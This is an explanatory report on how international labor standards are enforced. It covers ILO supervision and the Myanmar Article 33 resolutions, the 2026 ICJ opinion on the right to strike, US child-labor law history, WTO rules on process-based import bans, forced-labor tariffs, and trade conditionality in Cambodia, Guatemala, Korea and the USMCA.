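The ILO also depends on money from the governments it supervises. Davar's *מאות עובדי ארגון העבודה הבינלאומי הפגינו בז'נבה נגד קיצוץ מתוכנן* reports that members owed more than 260 million Swiss francs in unpaid dues, close to 70% of it from the United States. In response, the ILO's director-general planned to cut about 120 filled posts, or 7% of the staff, over two years, as well as about 180 vacant ones. A global union federation warned that every cut would weaken the ILO's ability to supervise its conventions. A government can therefore weaken supervision everywhere by not paying its dues, without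 leaving the organization or rejecting any finding.

### Myanmar and Article 33

The conference first used Article 33 in 2000, against Myanmar, which had violated the convention on forced labor. ITUC-Asia Pacific, the regional branch of the main international union confederation, reports in its statement *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 Resolution* (2025) that 16 governments voted against the resolution, 13 of them from Myanmar's region.

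Myanmar's military seized power in 2021. In August 2023, a commission of inquiry reported on the country's compliance with the forced labor convention and Convention No. 87, and the ILO said the commission had found far-reaching violations of both. On June 5, 2025, the conference invoked Article 33 against Myanmar again. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025) reports that the conference adopted the resolution by consensus, although China, Russia, Belarus and Laos objected.

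The resolution called on governments, unions and employers to "disable" the military's ability to commit atrocities, according to *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025) by Fortify Rights, a campaign group that supported the resolution. Union leaders had expected it to impose targeted sanctions, but an Article 33 resolution cannot do that by itself. Fortify Rights warned that "words are not enough" and urged ILO members to carry out the resolution.

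The military called the resolution politically motivated (The Star, *Myanmar junta says UN labour resolution politically motivated*, 2025). Its labor ministry said no business would be affected (Eleven Media, *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses*, 2025). The ministry had an obvious motive to say this, but it could turn out to be largely right. If countries that buy half of a state's exports respond to a resolution by cutting their purchases by a fifth, the state loses at most 10% of its exports, and less if buyers elsewhere take the goods. China, Myanmar's large neighbor, had already objected to the resolution, so it was unlikely to cut its purchases.

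Forced labor was at issue in both 2000 and 2023, so the first resolution evidently did not secure lasting compliance. It may still have achieved something, since the generals who took power in 2021 could have undone earlier progress. The change from sixteen opposing votes to a consensus with four objections suggests that governments had become more willing to condemn Myanmar, though agreeing to a resolution is much easier for a government than giving up trade.

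Reports differ on how many times the ILO has used Article 33. Eleven Media counts one use before 2025, while ITUC-Asia Pacific's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025) calls the 2025 resolution the third in the organization's history. Eleven Media's count omits Belarus, against which the conference invoked the article in 2023. In 2025, Belarus was one of the four states that objected to using it against Myanmar.

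### Does ratification change anything?

Most governments never face a commission of inquiry, so the effect of ratification on ordinary members matters more. Davies and Vadlamannati found that developing countries that had ratified the two main conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practices.

More recent figures also show that ratification and restriction often go together. Novitz and Hendy (2026), in *‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’*, count 158 countries that have ratified Convention No. 87, which leaves 29 ILO members that have not. Vogt and Mehta, in *Breathing New Life Into Organized Labor*, cite a union confederation's index in which 87% of 121 countries restricted the right to strike in 2026. That is about 105 countries. Even if all 29 of the members that had not ratified were among them, at least 76 countries that had ratified the convention also restricted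 strikes. (This assumes that the index covers only ILO members.)

However, a restriction is not necessarily a breach. The convention lets governments decide how far its guarantees apply to soldiers and police, for example, and unions might count restrictions that a court would allow. The figures also don't show what these 76 countries would have done without the convention.

It is hard to tell whether the ILO can make states keep the conventions they ratify, because governments choose which ones to ratify. Suppose researchers score union rights from 0 to 100. Countries that already score 80 ratify a convention because it requires no changes from them, while countries that score 50 do not ratify it. Five years later, the two groups score 82 and 52. The countries that ratified are 30 points ahead, but both groups improved by two points, so ratification had no visible effect.

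Comparing changes instead of levels would solve the problem in this example, but not in others. Suppose a country scores 30 under a dictatorship. The dictatorship falls, the new government frees the unions and ratifies the convention in the same year, and the score rises to 60. Ratification may have contributed nothing to the increase, if the new government would have freed the unions anyway. But it might still matter a decade later, by making it harder for a less friendly government to ban the unions again. If both are true, a study of the first five years would wrongly attribute the increase to the convention, and would end too early to detect the later protection.

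Bias can also make ratification look harmful. Governments with bad records may ratify to look better. Ratification also exposes a country to more reporting and complaints, so researchers who rely on published violations may find more of them in a country that has ratified than in an equally bad one that has not. The worse practices that Davies and Vadlamannati found are therefore not good evidence that ratification did damage.

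### The employers' challenge

Supervision is harder still when the supervisors disagree about what a convention requires. Convention No. 87, adopted in 1948, gives workers and employers the right to form organizations and to organize their "activities" and "programmes", but it doesn't mention strikes.

The Committee of Experts came gradually to the view that the convention protects the right to strike. In 1959 it wrote that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1983 it considered a general ban incompatible with freedom of association, and in 1992 it stated that a union's right to organize its activities included the right to strike. Employers' representatives on the Committee on Standards had begun to object in 1989. They argued that the experts' job was to comment on how governments applied conventions, not to decide what the conventions meant. They also argued that a treaty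 that never mentions strikes can't be read to protect them.

In June 2012, the employers refused to discuss any case that involved Convention No. 87 or the right to strike. They and the workers could not agree on a list of cases, so the Committee on Standards examined none that year, including those about unrelated conventions. The committee resumed its work afterwards, but it avoided the right to strike in its conclusions.

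Bellace (2014) argues in *The ILO and the right to strike* that the 2012 challenge broke with a view that governments, employers and workers had long accepted. Employers had been objecting since 1989, so that acceptance looks less complete than she suggests, but they had never before stopped the whole committee's work over the issue. Employers have seats on the committee because the ILO wants them to help write and apply the rules, and in 2012 they used those seats to stop governments' cases from being heard.

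Negotiations failed to settle whether Convention No. 87 protects a right to strike. In 2015 the government members of the Governing Body recognized that freedom of association could not be fully realized without protecting a right to strike, but employers and workers still disagreed about the convention. In 2023 the workers' group and 36 governments asked the ILO to refer the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ILO, *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers’ group*, 2023).

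The Governing Body approved the request by 33 votes to 21, with two abstentions, according to the International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion*. It has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. If all the workers voted for the request and all the employers voted against it, the governments supported it by 19 to 7. The next day, the Governing Body decided against putting a new standard on strikes on the agenda of the 2024 conference, which left judges to interpret the existing text, at least for the time being.

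The workers had also wanted to ask whether the Committee of Experts could define the scope and limits of the right to strike. The Governing Body dropped this question before the vote, so the Court did not address it.

### The Court's answer

On May 21, 2026, the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The ILO had referred a question about the meaning of a labor convention to an international court only once before, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*. That referral led to a 1932 ruling on the 1919 convention about women's night work.

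The majority began with the text of the convention, which says that workers' organizations exist to further and defend their members' interests. Striking is one of the main ways they do this, so the judges thought that the word "activities" could include strikes. None of the convention's limits, such as the one for soldiers and police, excludes strikes.

The Court then found that governments had not agreed on this reading through their conduct since 1948. Most countries that had ratified the convention accepted the experts' view, but several had objected, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed it in the case.

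The majority found the agreement it was looking for in two other treaties, the United Nations covenants of 1966. One expressly protects the right to strike, and the committee that monitors the other has long read it as protecting that right too. All but eight of the countries bound by Convention No. 87 are parties to the first covenant, and all but seven are parties to the second. Four are parties to neither, so the Court looked at how each had behaved. It noted, for example, that Saint Lucia had never objected to the experts' view.

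The judges found the convention's drafting history inconclusive, and this is the part of their opinion most open to challenge. In 1948 the ILO's secretariat reported that several governments had stressed, apparently with good reason, that the planned treaty dealt with the freedom to form organizations and did not cover strikes. The majority replied that the secretariat had asked governments only about strikes by public officials, so most of their answers did not settle whether the treaty covered strikes in general. This is fair, but it means the drafters left the question open and the ILO's supervisors answered it later. The majority gave "great weight" to those supervisors' views in support of its conclusion.

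Judge Tomka argued in dissent that the convention protects how organizations form and run themselves, but not particular forms of economic pressure such as strikes. Judge Xue called the majority's approach "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Judges Abraham and Hmoud also dissented. In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) accepts the majority's conclusion but questions how it dealt with state consent.

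Consent is a real difficulty for the majority. A government that ratified in 1950 agreed to a text that did not mention strikes, and it may not have expected a committee to add them. If supervisors can expand a treaty, cautious governments have a reason not to ratify the next one. The objection is weaker for governments that ratified later, such as Kiribati, which did so in 2000, eight years after the Committee of Experts had stated its view plainly. If interpreting a broad word like "activities" required every government's agreement, any government accused of a violation could avoid the charge by disputing what the word means.

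### After the opinion

The opinion is not binding, and the Court said it did not determine the right's content, scope or conditions of use. An employer can therefore accept that the right exists and still dispute almost every case. For example, the opinion doesn't settle whether the convention allows a government to forbid teachers to strike during exams, or whether the Committee of Experts may decide this. The Committee on Standards now has a stronger basis for discussing strikes again, but employers and workers still have to agree on which cases it hears. The ILO expected its Governing Body to consider in November 2026 what to do next.

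Unions welcomed the decision. ITUC-Asia Pacific's *Right to strike upheld* (2026) says the ruling gives the ILO's supervisors legal clarity. Novitz and Hendy, two British labor lawyers, think the only surprise was that the judges were not unanimous, and they contrast the result with the approach of recent Conservative and Labour governments. Britain and the United States had both withdrawn their initial written statements to the Court, in 2024 and 2025 respectively.

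The opinion may have more effect through national politics than through the ILO's procedures. The day after it was issued, Canadian unions cited it in a warning against weakening their country's labor code (Canadian Labour Congress, *Canada's unions helped secure a historic ICJ ruling*, 2026). In the Philippines, a union coalition cited it in asking Congress to stop employers from dismissing, blacklisting or suing peaceful strikers (Daily Tribune, *Labor group seeks stronger protection for striking workers*, 2026). The country's Supreme Court had just rejected a sugar company's claim for 64.76 million pesos from a union over a 14-day strike. The coalition's president feared that the threat of such a lawsuit would still deter workers from striking, even if the employer was likely to lose.

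## May a country refuse goods because of how they were made?

The ILO cannot stop a country's exports, but importing countries can refuse them. A process-based import restriction limits imports according to how goods were made rather than what they are. A ban on shirts sewn by forced laborers is an example, but the ban on white phosphorus matches was not, because the matches themselves contained the poison. Americans fought over such restrictions between their own states before governments fought over them at trade conferences, and the two disputes had much in common.

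### Child-made goods in the United States

In 1916, Congress used its power over trade between states to restrict child labor. The Act, printed in the National Archives' *Keating-Owen Child Labor Act (1916)*, barred a factory from shipping goods to another state or abroad if, in the previous thirty days, it had employed children under 14, or had worked children of 14 or 15 at night, for more than eight hours a day or for more than six days a week. The same ban applied to mines that employed anyone under 16. A mill that sold all its cloth in its own state could still hire anyone state law allowed.

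The ban covered everything a factory made, whether or not a child had worked on it, so an inspector needed only to find a child at work and did not have to prove which goods the child had made. Federal inspectors could enter factories at any time. The fine for a first offense was at most $200, and repeat offenders risked up to $1,000 and three months in jail.

The Act also gave buyers a reason to demand that their suppliers comply. A dealer who shipped child-made goods escaped prosecution if the manufacturer had guaranteed in writing that the factory complied. A federal court blocked enforcement in western North Carolina the day before the Act took effect. Some mills there still wanted federal age certificates for their young workers because their customers asked for the guaranty, according to *Administration of the First Federal Child-Labor Law* (1921), by the Children's Bureau, the Department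 of Labor agency that enforced the Act.

Its inspectors had as much trouble establishing children's ages as British inspectors had in the 1830s. In one Alabama city, a doctor employed by the mill certified children without weighing them and took their word for it. Elsewhere in Alabama, a school principal in a mill town said the board of education, made up of mill officials, had threatened to dismiss him unless he issued certificates as it directed.

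The Supreme Court struck down the Act on June 3, 1918, nine months after it took effect. While it was in force, inspectors found 95 children under 14 in 109 North Carolina factories, fewer than one per factory. In the summer after the ruling, they found 622 in 53 factories, almost twelve per factory. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier visits almost entirely missed the western textile district. But the Children's Bureau also revisited some of the same mills, and one that had no violations in November 1917 had 17 children between 9 and 14 working eleven hours a day in August 1918. The later counts were probably too low, since managers kept inspectors waiting in the office while children went home, and some children hid.

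The bureau said that manufacturers who would rather obey the law find it harder to do so when violators go unpunished. A month after the ruling, North Carolina's cotton manufacturers asked for a state minimum age of 14 and the means to enforce it, although they had opposed state inspection before. The state passed a law in 1919, but the law set no limit on the hours of children of 14 and 15, and state officials let boys of 12 work outside school hours.

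### Competition among the states

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) began when a father in Charlotte sued so that his two sons could keep working in a cotton mill under the old terms. The decision includes a summary of the government's argument that whenever a state considered limiting child labor, its manufacturers objected that they could not compete with those in a neighboring state that had no limit. According to the government, legislatures had postponed or repealed laws for this reason, so the states "were not entirely free agents". The government doubted that child labor was cheaper, but argued that manufacturers believed it was and that this belief was enough to stop reform.

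A state might have been able to keep child-made goods out of its own shops, but its mills would still have competed with those cheap goods when they sold cloth in other states or abroad. Italian match manufacturers had a similar problem in China. The government also pointed out that Congress already banned imports made by foreign convicts, and said the ban was meant to keep standards from falling at home, not to help the convicts.

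Five of the nine justices rejected all this. They held that Congress could stop shipments of lottery tickets or impure food because the shipment itself led to the harm, whereas cloth made by children was harmless and the children's work was over before the cloth left the mill. The majority also held that Congress had no general power to even out competition among states. Employers in states with minimum wages for women were also at a disadvantage, and the majority did not think this allowed Congress to close the country's markets to states without them.

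(The majority also said that goods could travel freely thirty days after leaving the factory. The Act contained no such rule. Its thirty days ran backward from the goods' removal, so an owner who dismissed the children had to wait a month before moving his stock.)

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the four dissenters, replied that states could regulate their own affairs as they liked but had no right to send their products into other states on their own terms. Without a Constitution or a Congress, he wrote, "their power to cross the line would depend upon their neighbors". Countries that have no trade agreement with each other are in roughly that position.

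Congress next tried a tax, as it had with matches. Factories that broke the child labor standards would owe 10% of their net profits. The Court struck that down too, in 1922, and a constitutional amendment stalled later in the decade. In 1938 Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which in its first year set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and required extra pay after 44 hours a week. The government prosecuted a Georgia lumber manufacturer who had ignored it, and in *United States v. Darby* (1941) the Supreme Court upheld the law and overruled *Hammer*. It held that Congress could stop producers from using trade between states to undersell others with goods made under poor conditions. The Court also abandoned the distinction between harmful and harmless goods and let Congress regulate factories directly as well as shipments.

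The lumber manufacturer's lawyer had warned that Congress would be able to force one region's living standards on another. He had a point, since the Court did not explain where fair competition on wages ended and unfair competition began, and left that to Congress. But Georgia was represented in Congress, so it took part in the decision even when it lost.

The government also argued in the case that Congress had to be able to act for all the states, because the Constitution kept each one from shutting out goods made under poor conditions. That argument does not carry over to world trade. Trade agreements also limit a country's power to shut out goods, but there is no world legislature to set a common labor standard.

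### The social clause

Governments came close to filling part of this gap after the Second World War. The Havana Charter of 1948 would have created an International Trade Organization. Article 7 of the charter recognized that unfair labor conditions, particularly in production for export, cause difficulties in trade, and it would have required each member to take whatever action was "appropriate and feasible" against them at home. The article tied fair standards to productivity, so a poor country would not have had to match a rich one's wages. But the US Congress never approved the charter, and it never took effect. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 survived, but it had no general article on labor. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered the GATT since 1995.

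Unions and some governments spent much of the 1990s trying to add a social clause to trade rules, which would allow trade penalties for violations of basic labor rights. The main international union confederation proposed that the ILO and the WTO jointly examine complaints and give a government time and help to improve before anyone restricted its trade. The United States and France were among the clause's leading supporters, but European governments were divided, and Britain opposed it. Most developing countries also opposed it, with India and Malaysia among the most outspoken. Indian unions objected too, so there were unions on both sides of the dispute.

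The opponents won at the WTO's first ministerial conference, in Singapore in 1996. In paragraph 4 of their declaration, ministers renewed their commitment to core labor standards but named the ILO as the body responsible for them, and the ILO gained no new way to impose penalties. The ministers also rejected the use of labor standards for protectionist purposes and agreed that the comparative advantage of low-wage countries "must in no way be put into question".

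In Seattle in 1999, the United States asked for a WTO working group on labor, and the European Union proposed a joint forum with the ILO. During the conference, President Clinton told a newspaper that he eventually wanted to go further and back labor standards with trade sanctions, confirming what some developing countries had suspected. The conference collapsed, though labor was only one reason. Governments also disagreed about agriculture, many delegates complained of being shut out of the negotiations, and protesters had filled the streets. Two years later, in Doha, ministers reaffirmed the Singapore text.

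Critics of the social clause feared disguised protectionism, in which rich countries would use labor rights as an excuse to keep out cheap goods. They had good reason to. Unions in shrinking industries were among the clause's strongest supporters, and importing countries would have decided when to stop buying. The United States has not ratified the ILO's main convention on union rights, yet it could have penalized other countries for violating those rights.

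Supporters replied that the core standards concern forced labor, child labor, discrimination and the freedom to form unions, and do not set a wage. An invented example suggests that the standards would do little to protect workers in rich countries, and that the main commercial benefit would go to poor countries that already meet them. Suppose that sewing a shirt costs $6 in wages in Ohio and 60 cents in Bangladesh. If free unions raised Bangladeshi wages by a third, the cost there would be 80 cents, still far below Ohio's. But a Cambodian factory that already allowed unions and paid 65 cents would go from being slightly more expensive than its Bangladeshi rival to being clearly cheaper.

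This is a good answer to the claim that core standards would take away poor countries' advantage, but it does not deal with the risk of abuse. A government that wanted to protect its shirtmakers could still accuse Bangladesh of a violation and keep out Bangladeshi shirts while the two sides argued. The case for a social clause therefore depended on who would judge violations, and developing countries did not trust the likely judges.

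### What trade law allows

Without a social clause, a country that restricts goods because of labor conditions is subject to the GATT's general rules. It must treat imports no worse than "like" domestic products and may not favor one member's goods over like goods from another. With few exceptions, it also may not use import quotas, and a ban counts as a quota of zero.

WTO judges decide whether products are alike mainly by their physical properties, uses, tariff category and how consumers see them. A shirt sewn by a child has the same properties and uses as one sewn by an adult. If shoppers refuse to buy child-made shirts, a judge might treat the two as different products, but a government would be unwise to count on that. So a ban based on how goods were made usually breaks the basic rules and needs an exception.

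Article XX of the GATT lists general exceptions that let a country take measures "necessary" to protect public morals or the life or health of people, animals or plants. A country may also take measures relating to the products of prison labor or the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. Under any of these exceptions, it may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation or use the measure as a disguised restriction on trade. Only the prison exception mentions labor. Fear of cheap competition was probably as much a reason for it as sympathy for prisoners, as it was for the American ban on convict-made goods.

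The first important rulings went against restrictions based on how goods were made. The United States had banned Mexican tuna because the fishing fleet's nets killed too many dolphins. In 1991, a GATT panel decided that the rules on equal treatment applied to tuna as a product, regardless of how boats caught it, and that the exceptions did not let the United States protect dolphins outside its territory. A 1994 panel was less strict about territory but still rejected trade measures that worked only by forcing other countries to change their policies. GATT members adopted neither report, so neither became binding. If they had become settled law, labor-based bans would have had almost no chance, because workers in foreign factories are also outside the importing country's territory.

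The WTO's Appellate Body, its court of appeal, took a different approach in 1998. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require devices to let sea turtles escape from nets. The Appellate Body held that a measure could qualify for an exception even if it made market access depend on another country's policies. But it ruled against the United States for the way it had applied the ban. American officials had negotiated with some governments but not with the Asian ones that complained, had given some countries much less time to adjust, and had refused shrimp caught with the device if it came from a country that did not require it. The United States then negotiated more widely and accepted other methods that were equally effective. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

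In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body extended the reasoning to morals. The European Union had banned seal products because Europeans objected to the cruelty of commercial hunts. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but again found fault with the details, because an exemption for indigenous hunters in practice helped those in Greenland much more than those in Canada.

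These cases make a carefully designed ban on goods made with forced labor look defensible, because if cruelty to seals can offend public morals, then surely so can cruelty to people. A government would be safest if it applied the ban to its own firms too, targeted particular producers instead of whole countries, and gave exporters a fair chance to answer the evidence.

But no WTO ruling has addressed a ban based on working conditions. Judges have not decided whether public morals include the freedom to strike or a limit on hours, which countries disagree about much more than slavery. Nor have they decided whether "prison labor" includes forced labor outside prisons. It is also unclear how closely a country must be connected to the people it wants to protect. The United States had a link to the turtles because they migrated through American waters, but in the seal case the Appellate Body did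 not decide whether such a link is required.

### Banning goods made with forced labor

The United States has banned imports made with forced labor since 1930, under Section 307 of the Tariff Act. Until 2016, the law exempted such goods if American producers could not meet demand, so it allowed forced labor where it did not compete with an American firm. Congress then removed the exemption, which made the law much easier to defend as a moral rule.

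Customs officers rely on reports and other evidence to identify goods made with forced labor. They cannot detect forced labor by inspecting a shirt or a copper pipe, and they cannot enter a foreign factory at will, as the Keating-Owen inspectors could enter a mill in Georgia. When the evidence reasonably indicates forced labor, they can order ports to detain the producer's goods. In June 2026 they issued such orders against copper from Serbia and clothing from Jordan.

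The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, reverses the burden of proof. Customs officers presume that goods involved forced labor if they were made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, in western China, or come from a company on a government list. The importer must provide clear and convincing evidence to the contrary. Investigators cannot work freely in Xinjiang, and the presumption partly makes up for this because importers gain nothing by keeping poor records. It also hurts suppliers who used no forced labor but cannot prove it.

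Customs has stopped thousands of shipments under this law, which shows that officers use it but not how much forced labor remains. Detentions could fall because employers stopped using forced labor, because importers found other suppliers, or because exporters hid the origin of their cotton more carefully. Importers can also send many detained goods to a country with no ban, so, as with matches, closing one market has less effect when others stay open.

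The European Union adopted its own regulation in 2024, due to apply from December 2027. It will ban the sale and export of products made with forced labor. The ban covers products made inside the EU too, which should help it meet the equal-treatment rule. Unlike the American law on Xinjiang, the regulation does not presume that goods from a particular region were made with forced labor, so authorities will generally have to prove it. This is fairer to exporters, but it may leave many cases unproved in places that investigators cannot visit.

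### Tariffs on sixty economies

In July 2026, the United States imposed tariffs to make other countries ban imports made with forced labor, as it does. The Office of the US Trade Representative, or USTR (2026), had investigated 60 economies and concluded that none effectively enforced such a ban. According to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026), the USTR found that 54 had no ban and six had one but did not enforce it. The six included the European Union, whose regulation did not yet apply.

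These tariffs apply even to goods from a foreign factory that has never used forced labor, because its government does not keep out goods made with forced labor elsewhere. USTR says the 60 economies supply 99.4% of American imports, though it exempted some products. It set the rate at 10% for most countries that had a ban on such imports, had a partial one or had promised one in a trade agreement, and at 12.5% for most others.

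The incentive to adopt a ban is therefore small compared with the tariff. On a taxed shipment worth $1 million, the American importer owes $125,000 if the exporting country has done nothing and $100,000 if it has a ban. Some countries can also win exemptions for particular products, which makes the reward larger for them. But a tariff meant only to spread bans would presumably end once a country had adopted and enforced one.

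Two small American businesses sued the day after the announcement, arguing that USTR had not explained how nearly uniform tariffs on such different economies would change foreign import policies (The Korea Times, *2 US businesses sue Trump gov't over new Section 301 tariffs*, 2026). Their lawyers also noted that the tariffs took effect the day a 10% global tariff expired. In February the Supreme Court had struck down earlier tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Twenty-five Democratic-led states also sued over the new tariffs, according to Mint's *Trump's 'forced labour' tariffs face legal scrutiny*. The Court of International Trade was still receiving arguments in late October (Moroses, *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*, 2026).

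USTR replies that decades of moral persuasion have not ended forced labor. It says that ten trading partners have agreed to adopt bans and that others enacted them in the weeks before the tariffs. The pressure seems to have produced new laws. Enforcement is much less certain, because governments that pass a law to avoid a tariff have little reason to pay for investigators, and the United States alone decides whether they have done enough. The timing and the 10% minimum make the charge of disguised protectionism unusually persuasive.

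The WTO is unlikely to settle the matter. Its Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to this body, which has no members. The United States did this in 2020, after a panel rejected its claim that earlier tariffs on Chinese goods were necessary to protect public morals. The panel found that American officials had not adequately explained how taxing those particular goods served the moral purpose. A panel could raise the same objection to the tariffs of 2026, but the United States could block that ruling with another appeal.

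The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. So a narrow ban aimed at real forced labor may stay in force without anyone establishing that it is legal, and so may a general tariff whose stated justification is forced labor.

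## What happened when trade benefits depended on labor rights?

A government can try to change working conditions abroad without imposing a ban, by offering a country lower tariffs or larger quotas on the condition that it respects specified labor rights. This is called labor conditionality. Some importing countries give poorer ones a tariff cut, called a preference, and threaten to withdraw it. Others enforce labor clauses in trade agreements. A few have rewarded improvement with extra access to their markets.

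Penalizing a whole country gives factory owners different incentives from penalizing a single factory. Suppose a country has 100 identical clothing factories, and a tariff preference is worth $1 million a year to each. One owner could save $50,000 a year by firing his union organizers. If this raises the chance that the whole country loses its preference by one percentage point, his expected loss is only $10,000, so he still comes out ahead. The expected loss across all 100 factories is $1 million, which gives the government a strong reason to stop him, if it is able to police factories and willing to offend their owners. But if the importing country could withdraw the preference from his factory alone, even a one-in-ten chance of losing it would cost him an expected $100,000, more than he would save by firing the organizers.

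A clause in a trade agreement usually puts pressure on the exporting country's government too, but a panel of arbitrators decides whether the clause was violated. This protects the exporter from arbitrary punishment but makes punishment slower. A reward can be as valuable as a penalty of the same size, and an importing country can give it in small amounts for partial progress, whereas governments hesitate to take a step as drastic as withdrawing a whole country's preference. However, better access works as a reward only while ordinary access is worse.

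### Cambodia's larger quotas

In the 1990s the United States limited how much clothing it imported from many countries. Its 1999 textile agreement with Cambodia let the country's quotas grow by 6% a year and offered a bonus increase of up to 14% if working conditions in the factories substantially complied with Cambodian law and international standards. American officials decided each year how much of the bonus Cambodia had earned.

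Neither government could rely on Cambodia's own inspectors, who were few and poorly paid, so the ILO inspected the factories. At first, factories could decline inspection and still share in the national bonus. To prevent this, the Cambodian government gave export quota only to factories that admitted the inspectors. The United States granted a bonus of 9% in the early years and a larger one later.

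Factories could admit inspectors without complying, but publicity helped raise compliance. The ILO gave managers time to fix problems, then published each factory's name and remaining violations where foreign buyers could read them. It stopped naming factories in 2006. In *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, Ang, Brown and colleagues (2012) found from inspection records that improvement then slowed, although compliance did not return to its starting level. The ILO began naming factories again in 2014, and Robertson (2020) found in *Lights On* that compliance rose.

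The worldwide quota system and the reward both ended in January 2005. Cambodia's clothing exports kept growing over the next few years, although many people had expected buyers to leave for China. Supporters of the program credit the country's reputation for decent factories. That may have helped, but the United States and the European Union also restricted several kinds of Chinese clothing until about 2008, so Cambodia did not immediately face full competition from its strongest rival. Monitoring continued because buyers still wanted it and the government still required it of exporters.

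The program did less for unions. Gunmen killed Chea Vichea, a prominent union leader, in 2004, while the quota bonus was still available, and security forces shot and killed striking garment workers in January 2014. ILO inspectors can check fire exits and wage records but have little power over the police. In 2020 the EU withdrew tariff-free access for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to it, partly over labor rights.

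### Guatemala and the effect on trade

The United States' trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic, signed in 2004, was supposed to make labor commitments enforceable. In April 2008 American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labor laws, but an arbitration panel did not rule until June 2017. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) counts only four claims that have gone forward under the 2004 agreement.

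The United States had to prove that Guatemala failed to enforce its labor laws, that the failure was sustained or recurring, and that it affected trade. The panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders for 74 workers at eight workplaces. But it held that a failure affected trade only if it gave some competitive advantage to an employer that competed in that trade. The panel found such an advantage for only one employer, and it ruled for Guatemala because a single case was not a recurring course of conduct.

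The test required evidence that rarely exists. An owner who fires the organizers of a new union gains mostly by avoiding the higher wages the union might have won, and those savings don't appear in the company's accounts. The gain may also be too small to show up in export prices. But governments had agreed to a limited clause, and without some link to trade it would have let them litigate over any workplace in each other's countries.

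Negotiators learned from the case when they wrote the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020. The USMCA still requires that a failure to enforce labor law affect trade or investment. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), a panel now presumes that it does unless the accused government shows otherwise.

### Korea's ratifications

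South Korea's trade agreement with the EU, which applied from 2011, required both sides to respect the principle of freedom of association and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the ILO's core conventions. Korea had not ratified four of them. After years of discussion, the EU asked for formal consultations in December 2018 and then for a panel of experts. The panel could make recommendations, but the EU could not impose trade sanctions if Korea ignored them.

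The panel reported in January 2021. Korea argued, as Guatemala had, that the complaint was not about trade, but the panel answered that these particular commitments did not depend on an effect on trade. It found that Korean law wrongly excluded some self-employed, dismissed and unemployed people from unions. It did not find a breach on ratification, because Korea had promised only to make efforts and had done barely enough to meet that promise.

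Korea's National Assembly approved three of the four missing conventions the next month, including both of the main ones on union rights, and the government ratified them in April. Dialogue without sanctions seems to have worked here, though the panel's ruling was not the only cause. President Moon Jae-in had promised ratification when he ran for office in 2017, Korean unions had campaigned for it, and the Assembly had already amended the union law in December 2020. The pending case probably made further delay more embarrassing, and the seven years of talks before the EU brought it had achieved much less.

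The EU itself wanted a stronger means of enforcement than embarrassment. In 2022 it announced that future trade agreements could allow sanctions, as a last resort, for serious breaches of core labor principles. Its agreement with New Zealand was the first to include such sanctions.

### One factory at a time

The USMCA's rapid response mechanism lets the United States act against a single Mexican workplace that denies workers the right to form unions or bargain collectively. It covers workplaces in manufacturing, services and mining, but not agriculture, if their output crosses the border or competes with goods or services that do. Canada has a similar arrangement with Mexico.

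Anyone can petition a committee run by the US Department of Labor and the Office of the US Trade Representative. If the committee finds credible evidence, the United States asks Mexico to investigate. The time limits are short, according to Brookings and El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026).

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The US committee reviews the petition | 30 days |
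| Mexico decides whether to investigate | 10 days from the US request |
| Mexico completes its investigation | 45 days from the US request |
| If Mexico finds a violation, the governments negotiate a remedy | 10 days |

If they cannot agree, the United States can ask for a panel of labor experts. If the panel finds against the factory, the United States can remove the factory's tariff benefits or impose other penalties, and it can eventually refuse goods from repeat offenders.

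The pressure starts much earlier, when the United States asks Mexico to investigate. At that point Washington usually also stops settling the final duty on the factory's shipments, so the importer does not know whether it will later owe the full tariff. Suppose a plant ships $50 million of parts a year and the ordinary tariff is 2.5%. Losing its benefits would cost $1.25 million a year. It could now cost more, because the 10% forced-labor tariff that the United States imposed on Mexico in July 2026 exempts only goods that qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA, according to *Labor* (2026), a tracker from the importers' association ICPA. If the plant lost that exemption too, the total would be $6.25 million a year, far more than the cost of reinstating a dozen workers.

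The first case that the United States took up (the second, according to Brookings) concerned a General Motors plant with 6,500 employees in Silao. Mexico's 2019 labor reform required workers to vote on their existing union contracts, many of which unions had signed without asking them. Mexican officials halted the Silao vote in April 2021 after finding that someone had destroyed ballots, and the United States asked for a review in May. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Labor Rights USMCA Cases* dates the governments' agreement to July, a second contract vote to August, and a union election to the following February. Workers rejected the old contract and elected an independent union, which negotiated a raise of 8.5%.

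The trade threat worked at Silao partly because Mexican law had just given workers the right to a fair vote, so American officials could insist on one.

### What the cases achieved

El Economista counted 54 cases by November 19, 2026, when the United States acted against Polygroup, a maker of Christmas decorations and swimming pools in Chihuahua. There had been 37 by June 2025, so the United States has opened about one a month since then.

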